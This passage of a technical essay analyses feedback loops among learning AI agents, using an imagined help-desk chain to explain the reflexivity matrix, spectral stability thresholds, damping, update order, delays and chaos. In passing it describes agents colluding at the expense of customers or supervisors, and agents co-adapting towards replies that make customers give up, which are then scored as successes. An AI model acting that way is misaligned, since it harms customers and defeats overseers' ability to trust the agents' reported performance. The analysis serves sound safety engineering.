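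OpenAI's account contains two examples of this kind of response. Users' complaints that a model was overfamiliar led the company to investigate its verbal habits. Later, after employees noticed mentions of goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company added an instruction to suppress them. The people who make such repairs know their own part, but if different teams own the triage and reply agents, perhaps nobody knows that the complaints began with an earlier change to the triage agent.

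### Loops that nobody designed

Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. In their example, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. If the product system improves, users may click on different reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks. Its new choices then affect which products users click on.

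Neither system has to read the other's output. They may belong to different companies, as with two investment firms whose prediction models influence each other's trading. The paper offers both cases as illustrations and doesn't measure either.

Hidden loops can also form through undeclared consumers of a model's output. Suppose the triage agent saves its summaries to a log, and another team builds an agent that reads the log and drafts new help pages. If the summaries get shorter, the help pages get vaguer. The research agent then finds vaguer answers, customers react differently, and the triage agent learns from their reactions. The triage agent's maintainers could inspect every agent in their own chain and still not find the one that writes the help pages. Sculley's group recommends restricting access to a model's output, because engineers with deadlines will otherwise use whatever signal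 is most convenient.

Slow loops are harder to detect, according to the same paper, and infrequent updates can make a loop slow. If each agent updates once a quarter, a year of data covers only a few trips round the loop, and product launches and new customers will also have affected the results.

For direct loops, Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. The company could send a random 5% of conversations through last year's triage agent and compare the results. But both groups would rely on the same help pages. If the new triage agent had made those pages vaguer, results would worsen in both groups, and the comparison would miss that part of the harm.

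### What counts as co-adaptation

In co-adaptation, agents adapt to one another, so each responds to changes that its own earlier adaptation helped cause. One test is to freeze the triage agent and let the research agent learn again from the same starting point. If the research agent now learns something different, the triage agent's adaptation was affecting it. If freezing the research agent also changes what the triage agent learns, the two are co-adapting. Learning involves chance, so the company would have to repeat each run several times. It would probably need simulated customers, because it can't rerun the same month with real ones.

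*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* defines co-evolution as joint adaptation in which at least two evolving units continually reshape each other's further evolution. The term is close to co-adaptation but broader, because the units can include the environment. In SEAD, one of the survey's examples, a customer-service agent faces simulated users who become harder to handle as the agent improves. This is co-evolution even though only one side is an agent doing the task. The survey also covers systems that revise their own method of evolving, which co-adaptation does not require.

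Collusion means that agents coordinate to gain something at the expense of others, such as their customers or supervisors. Two frozen agents could collude if their instructions or training had taught them to. Conversely, the triage and reply agents could co-adapt towards answers that make customers give up, without coordinating. Co-adaptation might still lead to collusion if the agents' rewards favoured it.

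An agent's environment is non-stationary if it changes while the agent is learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that this happens whenever several agents learn at once, and *Predicting the expected behavior of agents that learn about agents* calls the result a "moving target function". The target function gives the right action in each situation, given what the other agents do, and the agent tries to learn it. The research agent's target function changes whenever the triage agent changes its style, but a product launch can change it too, so non-stationarity alone does not establish co-adaptation.

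### Hard cases

Two agents do not co-adapt if only one of them learns. Jiang and colleagues describe a family of methods that train small, specialised agents to serve a larger frozen model. In one of these systems, AgentFlow, only the planner learns. It receives feedback on its joint work with the specialists it directs, but their pattern of response to a given instruction stays fixed. In a longer chain, freezing one agent may not be enough to prevent co-adaptation. If the company freezes the research agent, the triage and reply agents can still co-adapt, because the frozen agent passes on the effects of changes in the summaries.

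Agents that adapt only within a conversation don't qualify either. The triage and research agents might develop a shorthand while exchanging messages, then lose it when the conversation ends. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) also excludes such changes from the learning loop, which must alter something that persists between episodes. The shorthand counts as adaptation if an agent saves it to long-term memory or the company trains on the transcript. The boundary is less clear when a conversation continues for weeks, since an agent could carry a habit through hundreds of tasks without saving it anywhere else.

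Two agents that never exchange messages can still co-adapt if their outputs enter shared logs that both later train on, because each can then respond to the other's changes. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies a larger version of this arrangement, in which models learn from one another's text on the internet. If both agents learn only from old conversations written by human staff, they may develop the same habits, but neither affects the other.

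The loop can also run through a person. If an engineer regularly reads complaints about the reply agent and edits the triage agent's prompt in response, the triage agent is adapting to changes downstream, and the two agents can co-adapt through her. A single edit carries a change upstream only once, unless its effects lead to further changes. The engineer may also be learning. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews research on teams in which people and agents learn from each other, and on that view she is a member of the loop. She can recognise that last month's edit caused this month's complaints and decide not to make another, but only if somebody has kept a record that connects them.

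## When the loop settles and when it grows

Whether a loop settles or grows depends mostly on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small change. Over five trips, a gain of 0.5 shrinks a change to about 3% of its original size, while a gain of 1.5 increases it more than sevenfold.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes a real loop whose gain is easy to calculate. Eisen's lab wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Two sellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, had new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices and found that once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27%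 a day and doubled in under three days.

Eisen inferred these formulas from the prices alone, but they fit very well. Applying them for eight rounds to an early recorded price of $3,536,675.57 gives a price within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93. The price peaked on April 18, 2011, and according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. If both formulas had kept running, the price would have returned to its peak in a little over seven weeks.

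Neither formula looks dangerous alone. profnath's slightly undercuts a rival's price. Eisen suspects that bordeebook charged 27% more because it did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. But given profnath's formula, any markup above about 0.17% would have made both prices rise.

The formulas never changed, so this was feedback without adaptation. When agents learn, a change in behaviour goes round the loop, and the factor at each step depends on how strongly one agent's training responds to another agent's change. Calculating that factor requires a model of training.

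### A single learner

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied a single model whose developers keep retraining it on data it has influenced. In one example, the model predicts a coin toss and its prediction changes the coin's bias. If the model's current setting is θ, the best setting for the next version is μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's bias without the model's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. Retraining settles at μ / (1 − ε). Each round multiplies the remaining distance from that value by ε, so ε is the loop gain.

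Most models have no such simple formula, so Perdomo's group puts a ceiling on the gain instead. The ceiling depends on three properties of the problem:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the model.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, which is the score that training tries to lower.
- Curvature, γ, is how quickly that slope steepens as the model moves away from its best setting.

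One round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two versions of the model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below one, retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that no better rate can be guaranteed under the same assumptions, because some problems converge that slowly.

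Curvature is in the denominator because the best choice moves less when the loss is more sharply curved. Suppose the research agent is choosing how many passages to pass on. If any number from three to eight scores almost equally well, the loss is nearly flat, and slightly different summaries could move the best number from three to eight. If the score falls sharply on either side of four, the same change in the summaries will hardly move the best number.

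### The reflexivity matrix

With several learners, feedback may be strong between some agents and absent between others. A single number cannot record these differences, so *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a table. The paper is theoretical, and its only experiments are simulations with artificial matrices.

In this model, each agent i has a behaviour w_i, a list of numbers such as a neural network's weights. The behaviours of all the agents, written w, determine the data each agent sees. F_i(u; w) is the average loss agent i would have if it switched to behaviour u while the data stayed as they are under w. The agent's best response, B_i(w), is the u with the lowest loss. In each round, all the agents switch to their best responses at once, so w becomes B(w). A stable equilibrium is a set of behaviours that this step leaves unchanged, so that w = B(w).

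Each agent's loss has a curvature, μ_i. The sensitivity a_ij is the most that the slope of agent i's loss can change per unit of change in agent j's behaviour. Dividing one by the other gives the entry in row i and column j of the reflexivity matrix:

Γ_ij = a_ij / μ_i

This entry limits how far agent i's best response can move for each unit that agent j moves. In full, if the behaviours change from w to w′,

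‖B_i(w) − B_i(w′)‖ ≤ Σ_j Γ_ij ‖w_j − w′_j‖

where the double bars stand for distance and the sum runs over all the agents.

To prove the bound, let u be the best response to the old data and u′ the best response to the new data. The slope of a loss is zero at its lowest point, so under the new data the slope at u′ is zero. Under the old data the lowest point was at u, so the slope at u′ was at least μ_i times the distance between u and u′. The new data must therefore have changed the slope at u′ by at least that amount. The sensitivities limit this change to Σ_j a_ij ‖w_j − w′_j‖, so μ_i times the distance is at most this sum, and dividing by μ_i gives the bound.

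Two runs of the same chain with different starting behaviours can be compared by listing the distance between them for each agent. After one round, the distances are at most Γ times the old ones, and after t rounds they are at most Γ^t times the original ones. The long-run growth factor of Γ^t per round is the spectral radius of Γ, its largest absolute eigenvalue. If this is below one, the distances shrink to zero, so every starting point leads to the same stable equilibrium. With one agent, Γ is a single number, and the condition becomes the one that Perdomo's group found.

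The loop may take a very long time to settle. If the long-run factor is 0.99 and the agents retrain once a month, a disturbance takes about 38 years to fall to 1% of its size. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations of 100 agents, settling also slowed sharply as the spectral radius approached one.

### Three agents and a return path

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the research agent's best response moves 2 units for every unit the triage agent moves, and the reply agent's best response moves 2 units for every unit the research agent moves. Customers' reactions then move the triage agent's best response r units for every unit the reply agent moves.

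| How far this agent's best response moves | Per unit of triage | Per unit of research | Per unit of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0 | 0 | r |
| Research | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The loop gain is 2 × 2 × r, or 4r. Because the agents all retrain at once, a change crosses one link per round and takes three rounds to go around the loop. The spectral radius is therefore the cube root of 4r.

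Suppose a training accident moves the triage agent one unit away from equilibrium. The cause is temporary, so the agent returns to its old behaviour in the next round, but by then the research agent has responded to the odd summaries. The table shows how the disturbance passes from agent to agent.

| Round | Agent displaced | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Triage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
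| 1 | Research | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Reply | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Triage | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Research | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | Reply | 0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 6 | Triage | 0 | 0.16 | 1.44 |

With no return path, the disturbance rises to 4 and then vanishes. With a return strength of 0.1, the loop gain is 0.4 and the spectral radius is about 0.74, so the disturbance shrinks on each circuit and dies out. With a return strength of 0.3, the gain is 1.2 and the spectral radius is about 1.06, so the disturbance grows by 20% per circuit.

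In the first two cases the disturbance quadruples before it fades, a pattern called transient growth. An engineer who watched only the first two rounds would see the same doubling in all three cases. To tell a harmless chain from a growing loop, she would have to wait for the disturbance to come back to the triage agent and compare its size then with its size at the start.

Transient growth can be large in a long chain. With ten agents, the same doubling at each link and no return path, a disturbance of 1 would reach 512 before vanishing. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated a related case, in which 100 agents influenced one another in only one direction and each also affected its own data. The spectral radius was 0.5, but the disturbances still grew before they shrank. In a real chain, customers would receive the bad replies before the disturbance died out. A large disturbance might also change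 the agents' behaviour so much that the original matrix no longer describes it accurately.

A disturbance can also have a lasting cause. Suppose the company raises the penalty for long summaries, which permanently shifts the triage agent's best response by one unit. With a return strength of 0.1, the effect returns as another 0.4 units, then 0.16, and so on. The triage agent ends up 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, units from where it began, and the reply agent about 6.67 units. With a loop gain of 0.9, the triage agent would end up 10 units away, even though the loop would still be stable.

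A disturbance can also grow when feedback opposes it. If complaints about short summaries push the triage agent towards longer ones, the return strength is negative. At −0.3, a disturbance of 1 comes back as −1.2 and then as 1.44, so the summaries swing more widely each time between too short and too long. At −0.1 the swings die out, so complaints can stabilise the chain, but only if the agents don't overreact to them.

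### What the matrix adds

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, had already extended the single-learner result to several learners. They had in mind competitors such as ride-share companies whose customers compare prices. Their condition is

√( Σ_i (β_i γ_i / α)² ) < 1

Here γ_i is how far learner i's data can move when all the learners' behaviour changes, β_i is the smoothness of its loss, and α is a curvature for the whole group. γ no longer stands for curvature. If the condition holds, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) still rely on this condition for their statistical theory in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*.

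This condition adds up how strongly each learner responds but does not account for which learners it responds to. In the help-desk illustration, the left-hand side is 2.83 with no return path, 2.83 with a return strength of 0.1 and 2.84 with a return strength of 0.3. The condition does not guarantee convergence in any of these cases and hardly distinguishes between them, although their spectral radii are 0, 0.74 and 1.06.

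The 2s in the illustration depend on the choice of units. If we measured the research agent's behaviour in units twice as large, one 2 would become a 1 and the other a 4. The loop gain and the spectral radius would stay the same, but the number in Narang and colleagues' condition would change. For a return strength of 0.1, even the most favourable choice of units only lowers that number to 1.28.

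Mahrous and Di Pietro compare the two conditions for agents in a ring, where each moves the next by a factor of c. The spectral radius is c for any number of agents, while the number used in the older condition is c multiplied by the square root of the number of agents. With 100 agents, the older condition guarantees convergence only if c is below 0.1, but the spectral condition guarantees it for any c below 1. They show that the spectral condition is never the stricter of the two for agents with one-number behaviours and quadratic losses. They credit Wang and colleagues with an earlier spectral condition, from 2023, that applied only to a special linear model.

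### How well the assumptions fit learning agents

The guarantee requires strong convexity, meaning that each agent's loss must curve upwards everywhere around a single lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample without it, in which the loss is a straight line and the model's setting must lie between −1 and 1. Because the line has no curvature, even a slight slope puts the best setting at one end of the range. Retraining then jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however weak the model's influence on its data.

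A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover a language model that learns by changing them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives the first convergence guarantees for such cases. It requires the loss to be convex in the model's predictions instead, and measures the model's influence by how its predictions change. This suits a chain better, because the research agent responds to the triage agent's summaries and never sees its weights. Models with very different weights may write nearly identical summaries. However, the result covers only a single learner. The paper also notes that people often react to decisions based on predictions, which its theory does not cover.

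The model also assumes that small changes have small effects. In another of Perdomo's examples, the outcome is 1 if the trained model's setting is below one half and 0 otherwise. Each retraining switches the setting between 0 and 1, and no stable point exists. Similar jumps could occur in a help desk if a script passed a conversation to a human whenever its summary was under 30 words.

Real training rarely finds an exact best response. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if each round misses the best response by at most e, the agents end up within e / (1 − α) of the equilibrium, where α is a contraction factor slightly above the spectral radius. If α is 0.8, the final error is at most five times e, and if α is 0.99, it is at most a hundred times e. Imprecise training does not by itself destroy stability, but it matters more the closer the loop is to the threshold. Nobody can say how far a rewritten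 prompt is from the best possible one, however, so e is unknown when training consists of rewriting prompts.

Other results suggest stricter limits. When a learner retrains on a finite sample, Perdomo's guarantee requires εβ/γ to be below one half, and the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, so it would be astronomically large for text. If the learners take a single training step per round instead of training to completion, one theorem by Narang's group requires the number they use to be below about 0.29. That limit seems to come mostly from the theorem's step size, since another of their results only requires the number to be below one if the steps are small enough.

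The matrix also has to stay fixed, and learning could easily change it. For example, a research agent that has learned to ignore the length of summaries becomes less sensitive to the triage agent. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave changing matrices to future work, but an invented example shows the danger. Suppose that in odd months the research agent moves 2 units for every unit the triage agent moves, and in even months the triage agent moves 2 units for every unit the research agent moves. In each month, influence runs in only one direction, so neither month's matrix contains a loop and both have a spectral radius of zero. But a disturbance of 1 in the triage agent becomes 2 in the research agent and then 4 in the triage agent, so it quadruples every two months. An engineer could check for this by building one matrix from the largest value that each entry ever takes. Here its spectral radius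 would be 2, which correctly indicates that disturbances can grow. If it were below one, the guarantee would hold even as the entries varied.

### Above the threshold

When the spectral radius is above one, the guarantee no longer applies, but the loop may still settle, because the entries of the matrix are upper limits on the size of each effect and ignore its direction. Suppose each of two agents moves 0.6 units per unit of its own last change and 0.6 per unit of the other's, but one of them moves in the opposite direction to the other's change. The spectral radius of the reflexivity matrix is 1.2, but the opposing effects partly cancel, and a disturbance shrinks to about 85% of its size each round.

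The threshold also depends on how the agents retrain. Khorsandi and colleagues let a single model train on the average of its last two sets of data instead of only the latest. In a setting closely related to Perdomo's, where ordinary retraining can fail above one, averaging guaranteed convergence up to about 1.155. Damping, or moving only part of the way to the best response, can also stabilise some loops.

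Mahrous and Di Pietro make the stronger claim that the threshold separates stable learning from cases where every learning method can fail. To show this, they construct systems with a spectral radius of 1 + ε, where ε is now the distance above one. The agents know everything about their system except whether a constant push on them is positive or negative, and noise partly hides the sign. The right behaviour differs greatly between the two cases. The agents learn so little each round that for about 1/(2ε) rounds none of them can reliably identify the sign, and whenever an agent's behaviour suits the wrong sign, the group's loss is at least a fixed amount. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to time, whatever the learning method, even if the agents pool all their observations.

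The proof shows that no method can keep losses bounded for 1/(2ε) rounds in every system above the threshold. As Mahrous and Di Pietro say, some of these systems may still be learnable. The proof doesn't cover later rounds. The limit is 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01 but only one round at 1.5, so the theorem covers the fewest rounds when feedback is strongest.

More seriously, the argument doesn't depend on the spectral radius being above one. Every step of the proof still works if we replace 1 + ε with 1 − ε and keep the same noise, or even if there is no feedback at all. The losses come from the noise, which the construction makes larger as the system approaches the threshold. The guarantee below one, by contrast, assumes exact best responses and no noise. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge this difference in assumptions, but it means the two results together do not show that learning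 becomes harder when the spectral radius passes one.

Two simpler reasons support treating a gain of one as the boundary. In the help-desk illustration, the entries are exact factors rather than upper bounds, so the disturbance grows as soon as the gain exceeds one. Perdomo's group proved that a single learner's retraining can fail to converge whenever εβ/γ is one or more, even with a smooth and strongly convex loss, so a general guarantee based only on curvature and sensitivity cannot extend past one. Whether a disturbance grows in a particular chain with a gain above one depends on details that the matrix leaves out.

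### Stable but poor

At a stable equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can on the data that the agents' current behaviours produce. Other behaviours might produce better data, but an agent that only retrains on the data it receives has no reason to try them.

Retraining can settle at a setting that is only slightly worse than the best one. In the coin example, suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Retraining settles at μ / (1 − ε), or 0.25, where the average loss is 0.188. The best setting, which accounts for the model's influence on the coin, is μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, where the average loss is 0.183.

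*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the worst available setting. In a simple version, the model's setting θ can be anything from −10 to 10, the data point z always lands at 0.8θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. For a given z, the best θ is equal to z. Each retraining therefore multiplies θ by 0.8, and θ converges to 0, where the loss is 0, higher than at any other setting. If the developers had left θ at 10, z would have stayed at 8 and the loss would have been −30.

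Perdomo's group proved a limit on how far apart stable and best settings can be. Miller and colleagues argue that this limit is often too large to be useful. In this example it is 16, although every setting is within 10 of zero.

It is also much easier to check that a model is stable than that it is good. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can test for stability by retraining the model on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. To show that the model is the best, the developer would have to compare it with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would produce. With several learners, each one also ignores its effects on the others. Narang's group called it an open question how their stable equilibria compare with the best outcome for everyone.

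The help-desk chain also has the problem that customers who give up count as successes. If the chain settled on 25-word summaries and long replies, retraining the agents would change nothing and their scores would stay steady. To discover that longer summaries would serve customers better, the company would have to try them long enough for the research and reply agents to adapt, then count abandoned conversations separately.

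## The speed, order and delay of updates

The spectral threshold assumes that all the agents retrain at the same time and that each moves all the way to its best response. Real chains rarely meet these assumptions. One agent may change every few hours and another once a year, and an update may move an agent only part of the way. These differences can determine whether a loop settles, even if the agents' rewards and link strengths stay the same.

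### Smaller steps

If agents taking full steps multiply a disturbance by λ each round, damped agents, which move only a fraction s of the way to their best response, multiply it by

1 − s + sλ

because each agent keeps 1 − s of its old position. With half-steps, the new factor is the average of λ and 1.

In one version of the invented three-agent example, the return path reinforces the original change, with a loop gain of 1.2, and in the other it reverses the change, with a gain of −1.2. The table shows how much a disturbance changes per round in the long run when all the agents update at once.

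| Loop gain | Full steps | Half-steps | Quarter-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (reinforcing) | grows 6% | grows 3% | grows 2% |
| −1.2 (reversing) | grows 6% | shrinks 11% | shrinks 9% |

Here λ is again a cube root of the gain. For the reinforcing loop, the largest root is 1.063, and averaging it with 1 gives 1.031. Any average of 1 and a larger number exceeds 1, so smaller steps can slow the growth but cannot stop it. With half-steps, a disturbance takes about 22 rounds to double instead of about 11.

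In the reversing loop, the disturbance swings from one side to the other, which corresponds to complex roots. The two that matter are 0.53 ± 0.92i. Taking half-steps averages them with 1, which gives 0.77 ± 0.46i. Their size is now 0.89, so the swings die out. The agents had been overshooting the equilibrium, and half-steps reduce the overshoot. This loop settles if each agent moves less than about 88% of the way.

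A smaller step size can therefore stop overshoot, but it only slows reinforcement. If short summaries lead to replies that reward even shorter summaries, smaller steps just give the company more time to notice. But in this example, if the reversing gain is −8 or stronger, no step size shared by all three agents stops the overshoot, because the correction always gets back to the triage agent too late.

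### Taking turns

Suppose the triage and research agents both do best when they use the same labels for problems. There are two sets of labels, and each agent starts with a different one. If both switch at once, they still disagree, and they can keep swapping forever. If only one switches, they agree after a single update.

Taking turns does not help every loop. In the three-agent example with full steps, suppose the triage agent updates first, then the research agent, then the reply agent, each responding to the latest version of the others. A change now goes all the way round the loop in one sweep instead of three rounds, so a disturbance grows by 20% per sweep with a gain of 1.2 and shrinks by 60% with a gain of 0.4. If the agents update in the opposite order, a change takes two sweeps to go round. The order affects how quickly the disturbance grows or shrinks, but not which of the two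 happens.

Order matters more when agents take small steps in a contest. In a standard example, one player picks a number x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other picks y and tries to make it large. In each round, the first player subtracts ηy from x and the second adds ηx to y, where η is the step size. If they move at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium at x = y = 0 is multiplied by √(1 + η²) each round, so with η = 0.1 it grows about 145-fold in 1,000 rounds. If the second player updates only after seeing the first player's new x, the distance stays within about 5% of where it started.

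Proofs of this difference go back at least to *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous updates diverge in such games at any constant step size. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that, below a certain step size, alternating players don't converge either but circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

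Alternating updates do better than simultaneous ones in some other games. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) generated random games with 1,000 dimensions and added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. With the same settings, alternating updates converged and simultaneous ones diverged in two of three games. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studied players whose choices have limits, as probabilities do. Its numerical analysis suggests that cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many alternating updates, but a hundred times as many simultaneous ones.

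In these contests, one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas the agents in a help-desk chain mostly want compatible things. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general result. It draws every payoff at random and lets players switch to their best responses one at a time. The players are in equilibrium when each has settled on a single action and none wants to change. With more than two players, as the games get larger, the share of games in which a fixed rotation leads to an equilibrium falls towards zero. If the next player to move is chosen at random, the players reach an equilibrium in almost every game that has one. In a three-player example, a fixed rotation repeats the same four combinations of actions for ever, but a random order eventually breaks out of the cycle.

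This is not a good reason for a company to randomise its release schedule, because payoffs drawn at random have no structure and those in real chains have a lot. Heinrich and colleagues point out that the order hardly matters in "potential games", where a single score rises whenever any player improves its own position. The help-desk agents would be playing such a game if they all shared one reward, minus a penalty for each agent that depended only on its own behaviour. They would then settle in any order if they updated one at a time and each chose its exact best response. The agents in the running example don't share a reward, so they lack this guarantee.

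The size of a move also interacts with its timing. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) reviews work by Amiet and colleagues on two-player games with many actions. Players who moved to any better action, in random order, reliably reached an equilibrium if there was one. Players who always chose the best action tended to repeat a cycle of actions.

Staggered updating falls between updating all agents at once and updating them strictly in turn. In *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one agent learns at full speed while the others learn slowly, and the agents take turns being the fast one. The slow agents change little enough for the fast one to keep up, and no agent has to stop learning. The paper reports promising results, but only on cooperative tasks and with two speeds. Taking turns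 is not enough on its own, since the two learners in *JoMoHa* also alternated and their success rate still collapsed.

### Signals that arrive late

If the agents update several times before a customer writes back, the triage agent learns from the effects of an earlier version of the chain.

Delay can undo the benefit of damping. Suppose that in the reversing example, with a gain of −1.2 and half-steps, customers' reactions take extra rounds to reach the triage agent. The loop still settles if the extra delay is six rounds, but the swings grow if it is seven. With quarter-steps, the loop settles with an extra delay of up to 18 rounds. An agent that gets its feedback late should therefore take smaller steps or update less often.

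In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) proved that even one round of delay can make a learning rule fail when it would otherwise work. They used matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each player keeps a running total of how well each action would have done and favours the one with the higher total. Under this basic rule, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium and move further from it. An "optimistic" version counts the latest result one extra time, as a forecast of the next round. Without delay, this makes the strategies spiral in towards the equilibrium.

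If m is the delay in rounds and n is the number of extra times each player counts the latest result, the sign of

m − n + ½

determines whether the circles grow or shrink. The basic rule without delay gives ½, so they grow. The optimistic rule gives −½, but a delay of one round brings it back to ½. Counting the latest result more often than the length of the delay makes the number negative again. In an experiment with a delay of 10 rounds, the players settled when n was 11, 13 or 15 and kept oscillating when it was 9 or less.

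For a delay of 10 rounds, the remedy's guarantee uses a learning rate 66 times smaller than without delay. A later paper, *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (2026), proves that a related rule can shrink the distance to the equilibrium by a steady percentage each round despite the delay, and that forecasting further ahead makes this much faster. Both results concern simple games with a known, constant delay, whereas a help desk receives some reactions within a minute, others after a month, and none from some customers.

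### Chaos when agents predict a shared outcome

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) showed that overshoot can cause worse behavior than regular swings. In its model, several agents predict the same number, as hedge funds might predict a price, and their predictions affect it. Each agent's prediction is a weighted average of the available data, with positive weights. The outcome moves away from the predictions by an amount that depends on each agent's influence. The sum of these influences is the collective influence, L.

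These agents affect one another only through the outcome they all predict. None of them reads another's output, so they do not form a chain. The closest equivalent in a company might be several agents that learn from the same customers.

Each agent repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its error. Piliouras and Yu proved that the agents converge to a stable point if their learning rates are small enough and not too far apart, and some technical conditions hold. In this model the stable point also has the lowest total error, which is not always true in performative prediction.

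They also proved the opposite for any fixed learning rate. With two pieces of data and a common rate, the system becomes chaotic once the collective influence passes a certain level, which they call the carrying capacity. A chaotic system follows fixed, non-random rules, but it may never settle into a repeating pattern, and small differences in its starting point can lead to very different paths. The formal definition they use requires a large set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart again.

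The proof shows that some starting points behave this way, but not that most do. The simulations suggest that the problem could matter in practice. With L = 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, one agent's weight jumped erratically for all 100 simulated rounds, and noise in the data did not stop this. With smaller learning rates, the weight settled at 0.7.

This happens because, in their formula for this example, each round near 0.7 multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, this factor is −2.15, so each update reverses the error's sign and more than doubles its size. Nearby paths converge to the stable point again if the learning rate is below about 0.032. If the agents retrained fully in each round, the factor would be −14 until the weights hit their limits. Small enough updates therefore stabilize this loop, although it is far beyond the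 spectral threshold, because it reverses changes and its feedback arrives in the next round.

However, the highest safe learning rate falls as more agents join, roughly halving when their collective influence doubles. An agent could keep the same learning rate that was safe when its developers tested it and still become part of a chaotic system because other companies had deployed similar agents.

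### Fast and slow learners

A company can make one agent learn much more slowly than the others, rather than slowing them all equally. This is the idea behind two-timescale learning, which *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation* (2004) traces to Borkar (1997). The slow agent changes so gradually that the fast ones can treat it as fixed. Because they adjust to each small change before the next arrives, the slow agent can treat them as already settled.

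Let x be the fast learner's behaviour and y the slow learner's. At update k, x takes a step of size a(k) and y takes a step of size b(k). *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2023) gives the usual conditions on the step sizes:

Σ a(k) = Σ b(k) = ∞, Σ (a(k)² + b(k)²) < ∞, b(k)/a(k) → 0

The first condition ensures that the steps add up to enough for either learner to move any distance. The second makes them shrink fast enough for random errors to average out. The third makes the slow learner's steps ever smaller relative to the fast learner's. Steps of a(k) = 1/k^(2/3) and b(k) = 1/k satisfy all three, and by the millionth update the fast learner's steps are 100 times as large as the slow learner's.

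The standard theory also requires the fast learner to have a single stable point where it settles for each fixed behaviour of the slow one, and the slow learner to settle when the fast one is always at that point. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to data in which each observation depends on the one before, as in reinforcement learning. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (2024) examines what happens when there is no unique point. Its simplest example is a learner with a non-convex loss, as any neural network has. A fast learner of this kind might settle at different points after identical changes upstream.

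In the three-agent example, suppose the triage agent learns slowly and the other two settle fully between its updates. When the triage agent moves one unit, the reply agent ends up four units away, and the triage agent's new best response is the loop gain times its displacement. If it moves a fraction s of the way there, each update multiplies the disturbance by 1 − s(1 − gain). With a gain of −1.2 and half-steps, this factor is −0.1, so one update almost removes the disturbance. A small enough step now shrinks the disturbance even with a gain of −8 or stronger, because the other agents finish adjusting before each correction. With a gain of 1.2, the factor is 1 + 0.2s, so the disturbance grows at any speed.

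Real agents usually learn at constant rates, so the ratio between their rates never goes to zero. This may not be a serious problem. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez, 2020) showed that in two-player contests, a finite ratio is enough to make a suitable equilibrium stable, at least for players who start near it. But the required ratio depends on the game, and nobody has calculated it for a chain of language-model agents.

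### Drift through three levels

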